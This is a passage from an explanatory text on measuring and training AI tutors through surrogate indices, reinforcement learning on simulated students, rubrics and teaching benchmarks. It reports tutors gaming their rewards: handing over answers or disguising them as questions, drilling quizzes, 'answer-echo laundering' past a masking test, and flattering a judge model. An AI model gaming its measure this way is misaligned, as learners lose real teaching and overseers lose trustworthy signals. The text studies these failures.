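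A trial of Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten programme for four-year-olds from low-income families showed a larger reversal over a longer period. The programme had more applicants than places, so sites offered places in random order. Kelley Durkin, Mark Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants in *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior Through Sixth Grade*. At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who attended were ahead on tests of early skills, but the other children caught up during kindergarten. By sixth grade, the children who had been offered places had lower scores on state tests than those who had not, and more of them had disciplinary records or were receiving special education.

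The researchers needed parents' consent to give the early tests, so only about a third of the children took them. The later results come from state records on nearly all the children. That difference doesn't explain the negative later effects, because the comparison in the state records is between randomly formed groups. Nobody knows for certain what caused the negative effects. One possibility is that the programme spent its time on skills such as naming letters, which nearly all children soon learn anyway, and neglected things that would have helped them more later.

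*The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters, 2021) examined public preschool places allocated by lottery. It found no detectable effect on state test scores, but children who attended were more likely to finish high school and go to college. Tennessee's result therefore does not show that pre-kindergarten harms children in general. Early scores would have made Tennessee's program look better than it turned out to be, while later school tests would have missed the benefits of Boston's.

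### Effects outside the test

Preschool in Boston also reduced some disciplinary problems, which suggests that it changed something the state tests did not measure. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Kirabo Jackson (2018) looked for such effects among individual teachers, using records of ninth-graders in North Carolina. He estimated how much each teacher raised students' test scores and, separately, how much each improved an index of behaviour, which combined absences, suspensions, course grades and whether students moved up to tenth grade on time.

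The two effects were only weakly related, so many teachers who were good at raising test scores were ordinary at improving behaviour, and vice versa. The effect on behaviour better predicted later success. Compared with an average teacher, one at the 85th percentile for improving behaviour raised students' chances of finishing high school by about 1.5 percentage points, while one at the 85th percentile for raising test scores raised them by about 0.1 points. Using both measures together more than doubled the predictable differences in teachers' effects on later outcomes.

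The test scores were still useful, but a school that kept only the teachers who raised them would have lost many who helped students stay in school. Someone who judged an AI tutor only by test scores could make the same mistake. Suppose two tutors teach a nine-year-old fractions equally well, but from one she also learns to try a second method when the first fails, and from the other she learns to wait for a hint. She might get the same score on Friday's test with either tutor.

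These findings don't show that a company should reward its tutor for improving behaviour. Jackson warns against attaching high stakes to these measures, because people can improve some of them without helping students. A teacher could raise the index by awarding higher grades or no longer reporting misconduct. A tutor could make a child look persistent by giving her problems she was about to solve anyway. The measures predicted students' graduation when teachers' pay and jobs did not depend on them.

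An AI tutor also has less influence than a teacher who sees a student every day, and its log doesn't include suspensions or absences from school. The tutor could record whether a student tries a hard problem before asking for help, or returns to one she got wrong. But researchers would have to follow children for years to find out whether these habits predict anything important.

### Predicting the late outcome

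A team that launches changes every fortnight can't wait years, or even until November, to choose between two versions of a tutor. Medical researchers have a similar problem with treatments meant to prevent deaths many years later, so they often use an early outcome, called a surrogate, to predict the late one. For example, they may use tumour shrinkage to predict survival.

A single surrogate may capture only part of an effect. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) propose combining several in *The Surrogate Index*. Let *Y* be the late outcome, *S* the set of early outcomes and *X* what was known about each person beforehand. For the tutor, *Y* might be whether a child can add fractions alone in November, *S* her scores today and next week together with how often she asked for help, and *X* her earlier marks in mathematics. The surrogate index is the average late outcome among people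 with the same early outcomes and background:

index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

To use it, a company would need records of past children whose November results it already has. It would use them to estimate how *Y* depends on *S* and *X*. It would then randomly assign new children to the old or the new tutor, record their early outcomes, and calculate an index for each child. The difference between the two groups' average indexes is the new tutor's predicted effect on November's results, available within a week or so.

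The prediction relies on two assumptions, besides random assignment in the new experiment:

- **Surrogacy:** once we know a child's *S* and *X*, knowing which tutor she had tells us nothing more about *Y*. Any effect of the tutor on November's results must therefore show up in the early outcomes.
- **Comparability:** the relation between *Y* and the early measures is the same for the past children as for the children in the experiment.

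Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They used employment during the first year and a half to predict the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the actual outcome. This worked because early employment was closely related to later employment, and the programme had no large effect on later employment except through early employment.

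The same method could have been badly wrong about Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme. Children who know more at five usually do better at eleven, so an index based on the early tests would have predicted a benefit. Surrogacy failed because the programme affected the children in some way those tests didn't measure. Adding measures of behaviour might have helped, as Jackson's results suggest, but only if they captured whatever went wrong.

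Comparability can fail even if the tutor works as intended. The motivated volunteers in Taiwan might keep practising after a course ends, so a good exam result in June could predict a good one the following year. The same result might predict much less among pupils who take the course because their school requires it. A company that fitted its index to volunteers and applied it to everyone would overestimate the lasting benefit.

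### When a tutor optimises the index

An index can be accurate for every tutor a company has tried and still be a bad objective for training the next one, as the invented example below shows.

Suppose 60% of last year's children understood how to add unlike fractions. The company gave them all a quiz a week after the lesson, and 90% of those who understood passed, as did 20% of those who didn't. In November, 80% of the children who had understood could add unlike fractions, compared with 10% of the rest. From these records, the company calculates that a child who passes the quiz has a 71% chance of being able to add them in November, and a child who fails has a 21% chance. These two numbers are its surrogate index (leaving out *X* for simplicity).

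The company then tries two new tutors. One teaches better, so 75% of children understand. The other drills children on the type of question in the quiz. It doesn't improve anyone's understanding, but it raises the pass rate among children who don't understand from 20% to 80%.

| Tutor | Children who understand | Pass the quiz | Predicted success in November | Actual success in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
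| Last year's | 60% | 62% | 52% | 52% |
| Teaches better | 75% | 72.5% | 57% | 62.5% |
| Drills the quiz | 60% | 86% | 64% | 52% |

The index ranks the drilling tutor first, although that tutor produces no lasting learning. The index also captures only about half of what the better teaching achieved, because the quiz measures understanding imperfectly. If training searched thousands of possible tutors for the highest index, it would tend to find ones that raised quiz scores in the easiest way, and drilling is often easier than explaining.

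Among children who passed the quiz, 71% of last year's group succeeded in November, but only 54% of the drilled children did. The quiz has failed as a surrogate for the November result, because a child who passes has a different chance of succeeding depending on which tutor they had. This is another case of Goodhart's law, as the drilling tutor gave children a way to pass without understanding fractions.

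The company could wait for November's results and recalculate the index from the drilled children. Those who passed would have a 54% chance of success, and those who failed would have a 40% chance. The new index would be accurate for the drilling tutor, but its predictions would differ so little between children that it would be of little use for choosing the next tutor. The company would also have lost most of a term.

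Including more early outcomes makes the index harder to exploit. The drilling tutor would look less impressive if children also had to work out how to share two-thirds of a cake between four people and explain one answer on paper. But the index still gives each measure a fixed weight based on how earlier children behaved. A tutor trained to raise the total can gain most from whichever measure is easiest to improve, even if the others don't change.

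Researchers who train tutors on learning gain, the improvement from a test before a lesson to a test after it, run the same risk over a much shorter period. A surrogate index is safer when used to compare a few finished tutors that nobody designed to raise it. Even then, the company should give some of the children the real test in November, because only their results can show whether the index still predicts scores on that test.

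## Training a tutor on measured learning gain

A company could train a tutor to raise learning gain, as well as testing finished tutors for it. Researchers have tried versions of this since the 1960s. For most of that time, the software could choose only which exercise came next, as the algorithm in the Taiwan trial did. A language model chooses every word it writes to the student, so it has more ways to teach, but also more ways to raise the score without teaching.

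### Choosing the next exercise

In the older work, researchers fit a decision process like Atkinson's to data from past students and use reinforcement learning to choose what each student does next. By the end of 2018, they had compared sequences chosen this way with other sequences in about forty controlled experiments. In 21, students on the computed sequence did better than students on every alternative, usually by scoring higher on a test or mastering the material sooner. Ten experiments found no significant difference, four found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, and in one an alternative did better.

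The method did best on flashcard tasks such as foreign vocabulary, where it beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments. Compared with learners who saw German words in random order, those taught with Atkinson's vocabulary model did 108% better, and those who chose their own words did 53% better. Psychologists know enough about forgetting to predict roughly when someone will forget a word, and learning one word hardly affects learning the next.

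No experiment on ordering mathematical topics, which depend on each other, found a sequence that beat all the alternatives. Results were better in the ten experiments where the software only had to choose between types of activity, such as showing a worked example or setting a problem. Four of these found a clear benefit, and four more found a benefit for weaker students.

The number of successes overstates the strength of this record. About 70% of the successful experiments compared the computed sequence only with a random order or another weak alternative. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found a clear benefit for students in general. In several of the failures, the researchers had first tested their sequence on a single model of how students learn, and that model had overestimated the benefit. A tutor that trains by talking to a simulated student depends even more on such a model.

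### How TutorRL works

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a conversational tutor without using any human students. Their system, known as TutorRL, uses a small language model as the tutor and another, Llama-3.1-8B, as the student. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The student model gets a mathematics problem that it can solve between 1% and 60% of the time on its own.
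2. The tutor and the student exchange up to 16 messages. In about half the conversations the student opens with an attempt, and in the rest the tutor asks for one.
3. The student answers the problem several more times with the whole conversation still in view. The share of right answers is the post-dialogue solve rate, *r*_sol.
4. A third model acts as judge. It checks several times whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether its guidance was helpful. The teaching score, *r*_ped, is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.
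5. The system compares eight conversations about the same problem, and makes the tutor's words in the higher-scoring ones more likely in future.

The reward for a conversation is

*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1)λ

where λ is a penalty that the researchers choose. If the judge accepts the conversation, the second term is zero and the reward is the solve rate. If it doesn't, the tutor loses λ.

Suppose the problem is 1/2 + 1/3, the student always gets it right after the tutor says 5/6, and the judge always notices that the tutor gave the answer. Giving the answer then earns 1 − λ, while hints earn the solve rate they produce. With λ = 0.5, giving the answer earns 0.5, which is less than hints earn at a solve rate of 0.7 but more than they earn at 0.4. The tutor therefore earns the most reward by giving hints to students who are nearly there and answers to those who are struggling, even though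 the struggling students need the practice most.

With λ = 1 and a perfect judge, telling earns a reward of 0, so it could never beat hints. But if the judge misses one handover in five, telling earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, which is still better than hints that work only a tenth of the time. Raising λ to 1.5 lowers that average to −0.2. The judge will also sometimes reject a good hint, so a very large penalty may lead the tutor to avoid helping at all.

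Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a separate tutor for each of six values of λ and tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A different model judged how often the tutors gave the answer.

| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with answer handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
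| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Rewarding only right answers made the tutor give away the solution three times as often as it had before training. The largest penalty mostly stopped this but lowered the solve rate by 15 points. Results at intermediate penalties don't change smoothly (the tutor with λ = 1 gave away more answers than the one with λ = 0.75), so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

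Tutors with low penalties also gave away answers in the form of questions. They reduced the problem to a fragment such as "2+3=?" and left the student to fill it in. Asking a child to add three sixths and two sixths does the same thing.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe a trade-off between student success and good teaching. Part of it comes from how they measure success. The student retakes the problem it has just discussed and can reread the discussion, so if the tutor has written 5/6, the student can simply copy it. The 36.2 points therefore include copied answers as well as any skill the student could apply to another problem. The researchers acknowledge that a later test on new problems would be a real measure of learning.

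### Giving credit to the right sentence

TutorRL gives one score to a whole conversation and credits all the tutor's messages equally. If a tutor asked whether 2/5 is more than a half, told a joke about pizza and then asked for a common denominator, a high score would make the joke more likely as well as the questions. The credit given to useless messages should average out, but only over many conversations.

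Other researchers score each message separately, for example by predicting whether the student's next answer will be right. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of tutors built on language models, that frequent rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to game, while delayed rewards track learning more closely but are noisier. A tutor rewarded for the student's next right answer has an incentive to make the next question easy. A score at the end of the conversation reduces that incentive, provided the final test is good.

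### A harder test and two gates

Macina, Kapur and Sachan changed the test in *The Assistance Dilemma* (October 2026). The title is an older name for a problem every teacher has: a student given too little help gets stuck, but a teacher who gives too much ends up doing the work. Their training method, Eduardo, also uses Llama-3.1-8B as the student, but it differs from TutorRL in three ways.

The student takes the test on a problem it has not discussed. Another model rewrote each training problem with new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution, then solved its own version from scratch as a check. After a conversation about 1/2 + 1/3, for instance, the test might be 1/4 + 2/5, so knowing that the first answer was 5/6 would not help.

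During the test, the software also replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden", though the student can still see its own messages from the conversation. The tutor's explanations can therefore help only if the student put some of them into its own words.

Finally, the tutor can receive a positive reward only if its mathematics is correct and it does not hand over the solution. The judge fails a tutor that states the answer before the student does, names the method before the student has tried anything, or sets out every step except the arithmetic. This applies even when the tutor phrases the help as a question, so asking for the sum of three sixths and two sixths would fail.

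The system estimates the student's chance of solving the new problem from 16 attempts before any conversation takes place and 16 attempts afterwards. If the chance rises from *p*_pre to *p*_post, the gain is

gain = (*p*_post − *p*_pre) / (1 − *p*_pre)

If the student's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.25 to 0.55, the gain is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40, or 40% of the possible improvement. A rise from 0.70 to 0.82 is also a gain of 0.40, so the tutor is rewarded as much for helping with a hard problem as with an easier one. If the chance falls, the gain is the difference, so a drop from 0.25 to 0.15 gives −0.10. The student makes the first 16 attempts before the tutor is involved, so the tutor can't inflate the gain by making the student do badly at the start.

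Writing too much reduces the tutor's reward for a positive learning gain. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the tutor's private reasoning has a budget of 512. If every message ran to 300 tokens, the reward would halve. A tutor that fails either gate receives a reward of −0.2, regardless of what the student learned.

This makes the penalty easier to choose than in TutorRL, because telling the student the answer does not raise the measured gain much, so the penalty doesn't have to outweigh a large benefit. Macina and colleagues used the same settings for tutors of four different sizes. However, a conversation that passes both gates can still score worse than one that gives away the answer. If it confuses the student, so that the student's chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.30, it scores −0.30, while giving away the answer would have scored −0.2.

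Macina and colleagues also tested the TutorRL tutor themselves and found that it handed over the solution in 83% of conversations. The model it started from did so in 93%, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had measured 29% for that same model. The two teams used different judges and instructions, so the rates can't be compared across papers, and nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the definition of a handover.

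### Why telling survives a test it doesn't help with

Macina and colleagues checked whether the new test makes the gates unnecessary. It might, because the student faces an unfamiliar problem without the tutor's words, so a tutor that gives away answers should score badly and training should stop it from doing so. They trained their smallest tutor, which has 4 billion parameters, four times, once with the full method and once without each of its three parts.

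| Training | Measured gain | Answer handover | Preferred to a human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the problem already discussed | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

(An automated scorer made the comparisons in the last column. The 13% is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't contain an answer.)

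Without the gates, handover rose from 31% to 61%, while the measured gain hardly changed. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.21 to 0.29 with the gates and 0.20 to 0.27 without them, so the difference could easily be chance. The reward was almost the same whether the tutor taught the child or told the child the answer. Training changes a behaviour only when that behaviour affects the score, so a habit of telling that neither raises nor lowers the score can continue indefinitely.

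Surprisingly, giving away the solution made little difference to the learning gain. An untrained 14-billion-parameter tutor did so in 98% of conversations and still produced a gain of 0.19, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5% and produced 0.21. One reason is that the student improves somewhat just by writing out its own attempts before the test, whatever the tutor does.

Another reason is that the mask doesn't remove the tutor's words when the student has repeated them. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". A tutor could do the same with a method. If it explains how to turn 1/2 and 1/3 into sixths and asks the student to write that out, the student's own messages will contain a worked example when it has to add 1/4 and 2/5. Language models are very good at following examples in their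 context, so this may help the student almost as much as understanding the method would. One of the gates now rejects tutors that ask for such repetition.

The researchers trained each version only once and at only one size, which is an obvious weakness. The gap between 31% and 61% is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, but two runs of the same training can also produce tutors that behave differently, and nobody has measured by how much. A larger tutor might behave differently too. The 27-billion-parameter Eduardo tutor gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before its training, and no one has trained it without the gates. The finding that training on gain alone doesn't discourage a tutor from giving away solutions is plausible and has a clear explanation, but the experiment needs repeating to confirm the exact figures.

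### What training removed and what it left rare

The reward in Eduardo doesn't specify any teaching method, so changes in the tutor's habits show which methods the reward encourages. Macina and colleagues sorted the 27-billion-parameter tutor's messages from before and after training into 13 kinds. They used 100 conversations with a different simulated student, based on transcripts of real tutoring.

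| What the tutor does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asks the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explains | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplies an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirms or encourages | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates account for the fall in explaining and answering, but not for the rise in requests for justification, since the tutor could have avoided handovers by offering analogies or smaller hints instead. Training probably favoured these requests because a student who justifies a step writes down reasoning that it can reread during the test. Asking for justification is also good teaching by most accounts. In one example, the trained tutor asks a student for the key difference between two number sequences, whereas the untrained version explains the difference and tells the student which box to tick.

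After training, the tutor stopped setting the student independent work altogether. Teachers set such work as part of fading, which means withdrawing help as a child becomes able to do without it. With fractions, a tutor might guide the girl through one problem, give a single prompt on the next, and say nothing during the third. An Eduardo conversation ends after the first problem, so the tutor never reaches the stage where fading would help. The test that follows is already independent work, so setting more during the conversation would use up some of the tutor's limited turns and probably not increase its reward.

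Extending the conversation to several problems would help only if the simulated student could improve from one to the next. Llama's weights don't change during these conversations, and it has no access to earlier ones. Because the simulated student keeps no skills, the tutor never has the reason to step back that it would have with a child who had learned to find a common denominator by herself.

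Encouragement was rare before training and stayed rare because it hardly changed the reward. The simulated student is a language model, which may write that it is confused but doesn't give up mathematics because a tutor was curt, so encouragement has little effect on its test result. A nine-year-old who has just called herself stupid would need more encouragement than this tutor offers, and even a very accurate measure of the simulated student's learning gain would not reveal the problem.

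### PEARL's eight scores

One remedy is to reward the missing kinds of teaching directly. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a tutor this way. A judge model reads each finished conversation and scores it on eight dimensions:

- accuracy
- avoiding answer handover
- completing the lesson
- keeping explanations manageable
- guiding by questions
- prompting the student to reflect on her own thinking
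- adapting to the student
- emotional support

If the tutor stops before the lesson is complete, all eight scores become zero. The student never takes a test after the conversation, so the reward depends on how the teaching looks to the judge and not on what the student can do afterwards.

Before adding up the eight scores, PEARL adjusts them so that those that vary more don't count for more. Suppose that, among several conversations about one problem, half score 0.9 for avoiding handover and half 0.1, while half score 0.9 for emotional support and half 0.7. In a plain sum, the difference in handover would count four times as much as the difference in support. PEARL subtracts the average from each score and divides by the spread, so the higher scores become +1 and the lower ones −1 on both measures. Emotional support then affects training as much as handover does.

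Dividing each score by its spread keeps the most variable score from dominating the others, but it can also exaggerate trivial differences. If one conversation were rated only slightly warmer than the rest, dividing by the tiny spread would turn that difference into a full point. PEARL therefore rounds each score to one of five levels before dividing. It then weights the scores equally, though a parent might reasonably want accuracy to count for more than tone.

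As a side effect, training lengthened conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, probably because a longer conversation gives the tutor more chances to ask questions and prompt reflection, which the judge rewards. Chang and colleagues added a penalty for extra turns, which can lower a score within its level but not to the level below. Conversations then shortened to 6.9 rounds and the average score rose slightly, although the scores for guiding questions and adaptation fell by a few points.

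The training improved the tutor on dimensions that the simulated gain does not capture. An independent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the tutor 37.0 out of 100 for prompting reflection before training and 82.6 after. The score for emotional support rose only from 90.7 to 93.3 because the untrained tutor already scored well. These scores measure how supportive the tutor's messages seem, and a friendly tone raises them even if a child finds it irritating.

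Experienced teachers also compared whole conversations without knowing which tutor was in each. They preferred PEARL to its untrained version in 64% of comparisons and the untrained version in 31%. But they preferred GPT-5.1, a general model instructed to teach by asking questions, to PEARL in 52% of comparisons and PEARL in 38%. The judge used in training had scored PEARL slightly higher, at 92.9 to GPT-5.1's 91.8. This would be expected if PEARL had partly learned to produce what that judge scores highly, though the gap in scores is small. In a separate check, the judge agreed with teachers on 82% of pairs, but on only 69% of those where the two conversations were close in quality.

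Each PEARL lesson also covers only one problem, so scoring more dimensions didn't reward the tutor for preparing a student to work alone next week. A judge could reward fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, if it were added as a dimension, but would still have to guess from one conversation whether the tutor had withdrawn help at the right moment.

### Students who are language models

All these tutors trained on simulated students. Training Eduardo for 100 steps takes about 25,600 conversations, and nobody should put thousands of children through the early ones, when the tutor is still poor. A simulated student can also restart a problem from exactly the same state, so researchers can compare lessons without differences between children affecting the results.

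Llama at least makes real mistakes, because Macina and colleagues don't tell it to act confused and it can't reliably solve their problems. But its mistakes differ from a child's. It solves a typical problem in about 28% of attempts, so it can often get the next attempt right without having learned anything. A girl who believes you add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms will get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 every time until something changes her mind. A tutor could become good at prompting Llama to try again and still be poor at changing a child's belief.

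Llama is also unusually cooperative, partly because its instructions say that it will be tested and should work with the teacher. Chang and colleagues tried to build more varied simulated students for PEARL. A separate record tracks what each student knows, and each has its own levels of activity, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. When experts saw a simulated reply beside a real student's, they correctly identified which was which 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is quite a good result for the simulator, and better than those of two older ones.

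The simulators' differences from real pupils are easier to see over a whole conversation. The two older simulators never showed frustration or lost interest, and PEARL's did so in only 2.9% of its turns and went off topic in 1.6%. Pupils in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo went off task several times as often, and many wrote nothing after a mistake. A tutor trained on these simulators therefore gets little practice with bored children and no practice with children who end the session.

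For training, a simulated student needs to respond to good and bad teaching as a child would, so realistic replies are also not enough. A simulator could write childlike sentences and still learn as much from a hint as from being told the answer, as Llama seems to. Adak and colleagues warn that an easily exploited simulated student can reward the wrong teaching without anyone noticing.

Researchers often test a tutor on a second student simulator in case it has only learned the quirks of the first. PEARL's scores rose by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulators, so its gains did not depend on the quirks of one. But all three are language models and may share the same faults, and the scores again came from a judge rather than a test of what the student had learned.

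A better simulator may help. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor whose reward came from a model trained to respond to advice as students do. In a study with people, this tutor did better than the same tutor without reinforcement learning, and better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. However, its reward included two extra scores for the tutor's explanations, so the more realistic student may not explain all of the improvement. Such a simulator is also easier to check in chess than in a fractions lesson, because a program can rate the move a student chooses after getting advice.

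Tests on real learners are still uncommon. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching in 77 studies, but reported a later result for the learner or the task in only 34, and evidence on transfer or delayed retention in even fewer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both acknowledge that they have not shown lasting gains in real students.

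It would be useful to test the tutors from the Eduardo experiment with children. Researchers could randomly assign pupils to the tutor trained with gates or the one trained without them, then test each pupil alone a week later. The simulated student gained almost equally from both tutors. If children learned less from the tutor that gave more answers, the simulated gain would have failed to measure a difference that matters, and more training on it would not have fixed that.

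## Teaching rubrics and written rules for tutors

Tests of learning take time, and simulated students may learn in ways that children don't. A company can avoid both problems by grading a tutor's conversations against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for good teaching. Either teachers or a language model can apply the rubric. PEARL's eight scores were a rubric used as a training reward. Companies also use rubrics to compare finished tutors, and turn the same ideas into written rules for tutors to follow.

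A rubric can cover things that a fractions test misses, such as whether the tutor was kind to a girl who had just called herself stupid. But graders use it to score the teaching, and the girl may learn little from a lesson they all rate highly.

### Google's rubric

Jurenka and colleagues wrote a rubric for LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Google's Gemini model they trained for tutoring. They held workshops with 60 learners, mostly university students, and 34 educators, interviewed teachers and academics, and reviewed research on learning. From this they chose five principles. A tutor should keep the learner active, keep the mental load manageable, help her think about her own thinking, stimulate her curiosity and adapt to her needs. With teachers' help, they turned the principles into statements about a whole conversation and added others on accuracy and overall quality. Raters marked their agreement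 with each of the 27 statements on a five-point scale.

Two of the statements are in tension. One says the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly", and the other says it doesn't ask so many questions that it withholds information unproductively. A good teacher satisfies both by judging when a child needs to be told something, but the rubric doesn't specify when that is. During development, Google's team heard that earlier versions frustrated learners and slowed them down with needless questions. The team made the tutor withhold less, and its rating fell on the first statement and rose significantly on the second, a change that an average of the two would have hidden.

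Raters also disagreed in a separate exercise, where educators judged single messages on nine points. For each point, they decided whether the message ought to show it, and then whether it did. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.36 for LearnLM-Tutor's messages and 0.33 for those of ordinary Gemini with tutoring instructions. Raters agreed fairly well on whether a message explained a concept clearly (0.66), but hardly at all on whether it identified the student's goal or prior knowledge (0.03 and −0.01). Jurenka and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar overall agreement when people judge whether a model has broken a rule. They took the majority view of three raters, which removes some of the noise but can't help much if the raters are looking for different things. A tutor trained on ratings of either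 of the last two points would be learning mostly from random variation.

### Following each teacher's instructions

Google later stopped trying to settle on a single description of good teaching. *LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, 2024) drew on comments from schools, companies and government agencies, and on more than 20 follow-up interviews. It concluded that ideal tutoring is "prohibitively difficult to define" across ages, subjects and cultures, because what is right in one setting may be wrong in another. It therefore proposed that teachers and developers describe the teaching they want, and that the model follow their description even if a student tries to talk it out of doing so.

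To train the model to follow teaching instructions, the team began each example conversation with an instruction describing the teaching in it. A conversation in which the tutor withholds answers, for example, would begin with an instruction to withhold them. The instructions had to be specific, because a model learns to ignore vague ones that don't help it predict the tutor's next message. Raters then judged sample replies by how closely they followed the instruction, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to give replies that followed it closely. Reinforcement learning improved the model more than imitating the example conversations had.

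Education experts played learners in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the transcripts. No children took part. On average, the experts who compared transcripts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31% on the team's scale of preference strength, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%, and to the Gemini model LearnLM was based on by 13%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The change lets people with a better claim than Google choose the goal, but it also lets a tutor score full marks for faithfully following a bad instruction. The LearnLM Team distinguishes hard constraints, such as "do not reveal the answer", from soft ones, such as using a motivating tone. Graders can check hard constraints far more reliably, so training will probably favour them when the two conflict, as they do when a child is close to tears over a sixth hint.

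### The supervised trial with Eedi

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports on a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Researchers measured what pupils could do after LearnLM had taught them. The trial ran on Eedi, a mathematics platform whose human tutors help pupils by text chat. Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help if they got a unit's first question wrong.

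The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to receive either written hints or tutoring. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM. In the LearnLM sessions, the model drafted every message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. LearnLM was instructed to teach Socratically, by asking questions that lead pupils to find their own mistakes.

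| Help after a wrong answer | Corrected it on the second attempt | Got any later question in the unit right | Got the first question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the most interesting because it covers the first question of the next unit, which pupils answer without help on a new topic that builds on the previous one. But it's a single question with four options, and pupils answered it when they moved on, not after a set delay. Supervised LearnLM did 5.5 points better than human tutors, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the supervised sessions were better, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out no difference. The advantage over written hints is much more certain.

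The supervising tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Tutors most often edited drafts because of pacing, the reason for 44.3% of edits, or about one in nine of all drafts. LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described it continuing to ask why an answer was right when the child had the answer and wanted to leave. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, and one tutor thought LearnLM's emojis came across as fake.

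The 66.2% is therefore a result for LearnLM and a tutor working together. Nobody in the trial used LearnLM unsupervised, so we can't tell how much the tutors' edits contributed. Tutors edited only one message in nine, but they made many of these edits just when a pupil was about to give up. The comparison may also understate what LearnLM's drafts contributed, because the tutors worked in both kinds of session. Three of the five interviewed said they had picked up teaching ideas from LearnLM, which could have improved the sessions they taught alone.

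The pacing edits also show the limits of a rule about asking questions. The tutors said that LearnLM asked good questions and that its lapses came from asking them for too long.

### Grading the moment

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues tried to grade this kind of timing with a benchmark called TutorMoments. It starts from transcripts of human tutors teaching mathematics online to American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced mathematics teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible (scaffolding) or demanded more thought (rigour). For example, if a child starts a new problem and says she doesn't need help, the tutor should let her try it.

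At each of 520 such moments, a language model took over from the human tutor. It wrote three messages, and a simulated student replied to the first two. A second model then judged whether the first model had done what most of the teachers thought a tutor should do at that moment. A tutor gets no credit for a moment if it over-scaffolds, which means doing more of the thinking than the child needs.

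When several teachers commented on the same moment, they all agreed on whether it called for scaffolding in 68% of cases and on whether it called for rigour in 63%. Claude Opus 4.8, which did the scoring, was also better at spotting help than challenge. It found only 55% of the pushes for rigour that teachers had noted in a set of human transcripts.

Each tutor model ran under two prompts. The plain prompt told it to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The other explained the choice between scaffolding and rigour and warned against over-scaffolding, effectively stating the rubric. Macina and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 100 moments with a different simulated student and a different judge, and included their own trained tutor, Eduardo. The scores below are the share of rigour moments at which the tutor pushed the child to think harder without over-scaffolding.

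| Tutor | Tested by | Plain prompt | Rubric in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Macina and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Macina and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Eduardo-27B | Macina and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.67 |

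The human tutors scored 0.18 in the first study, but this doesn't fairly represent human tutoring, because the teachers had instructions to look for moments that went badly. Scores for the same model also differed between the studies: with a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.21 in one and 0.48 in the other. A company should therefore be wary of quoting such a score without describing the judge, the simulated student and the sample that produced it.

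### Knowing how to teach and doing it

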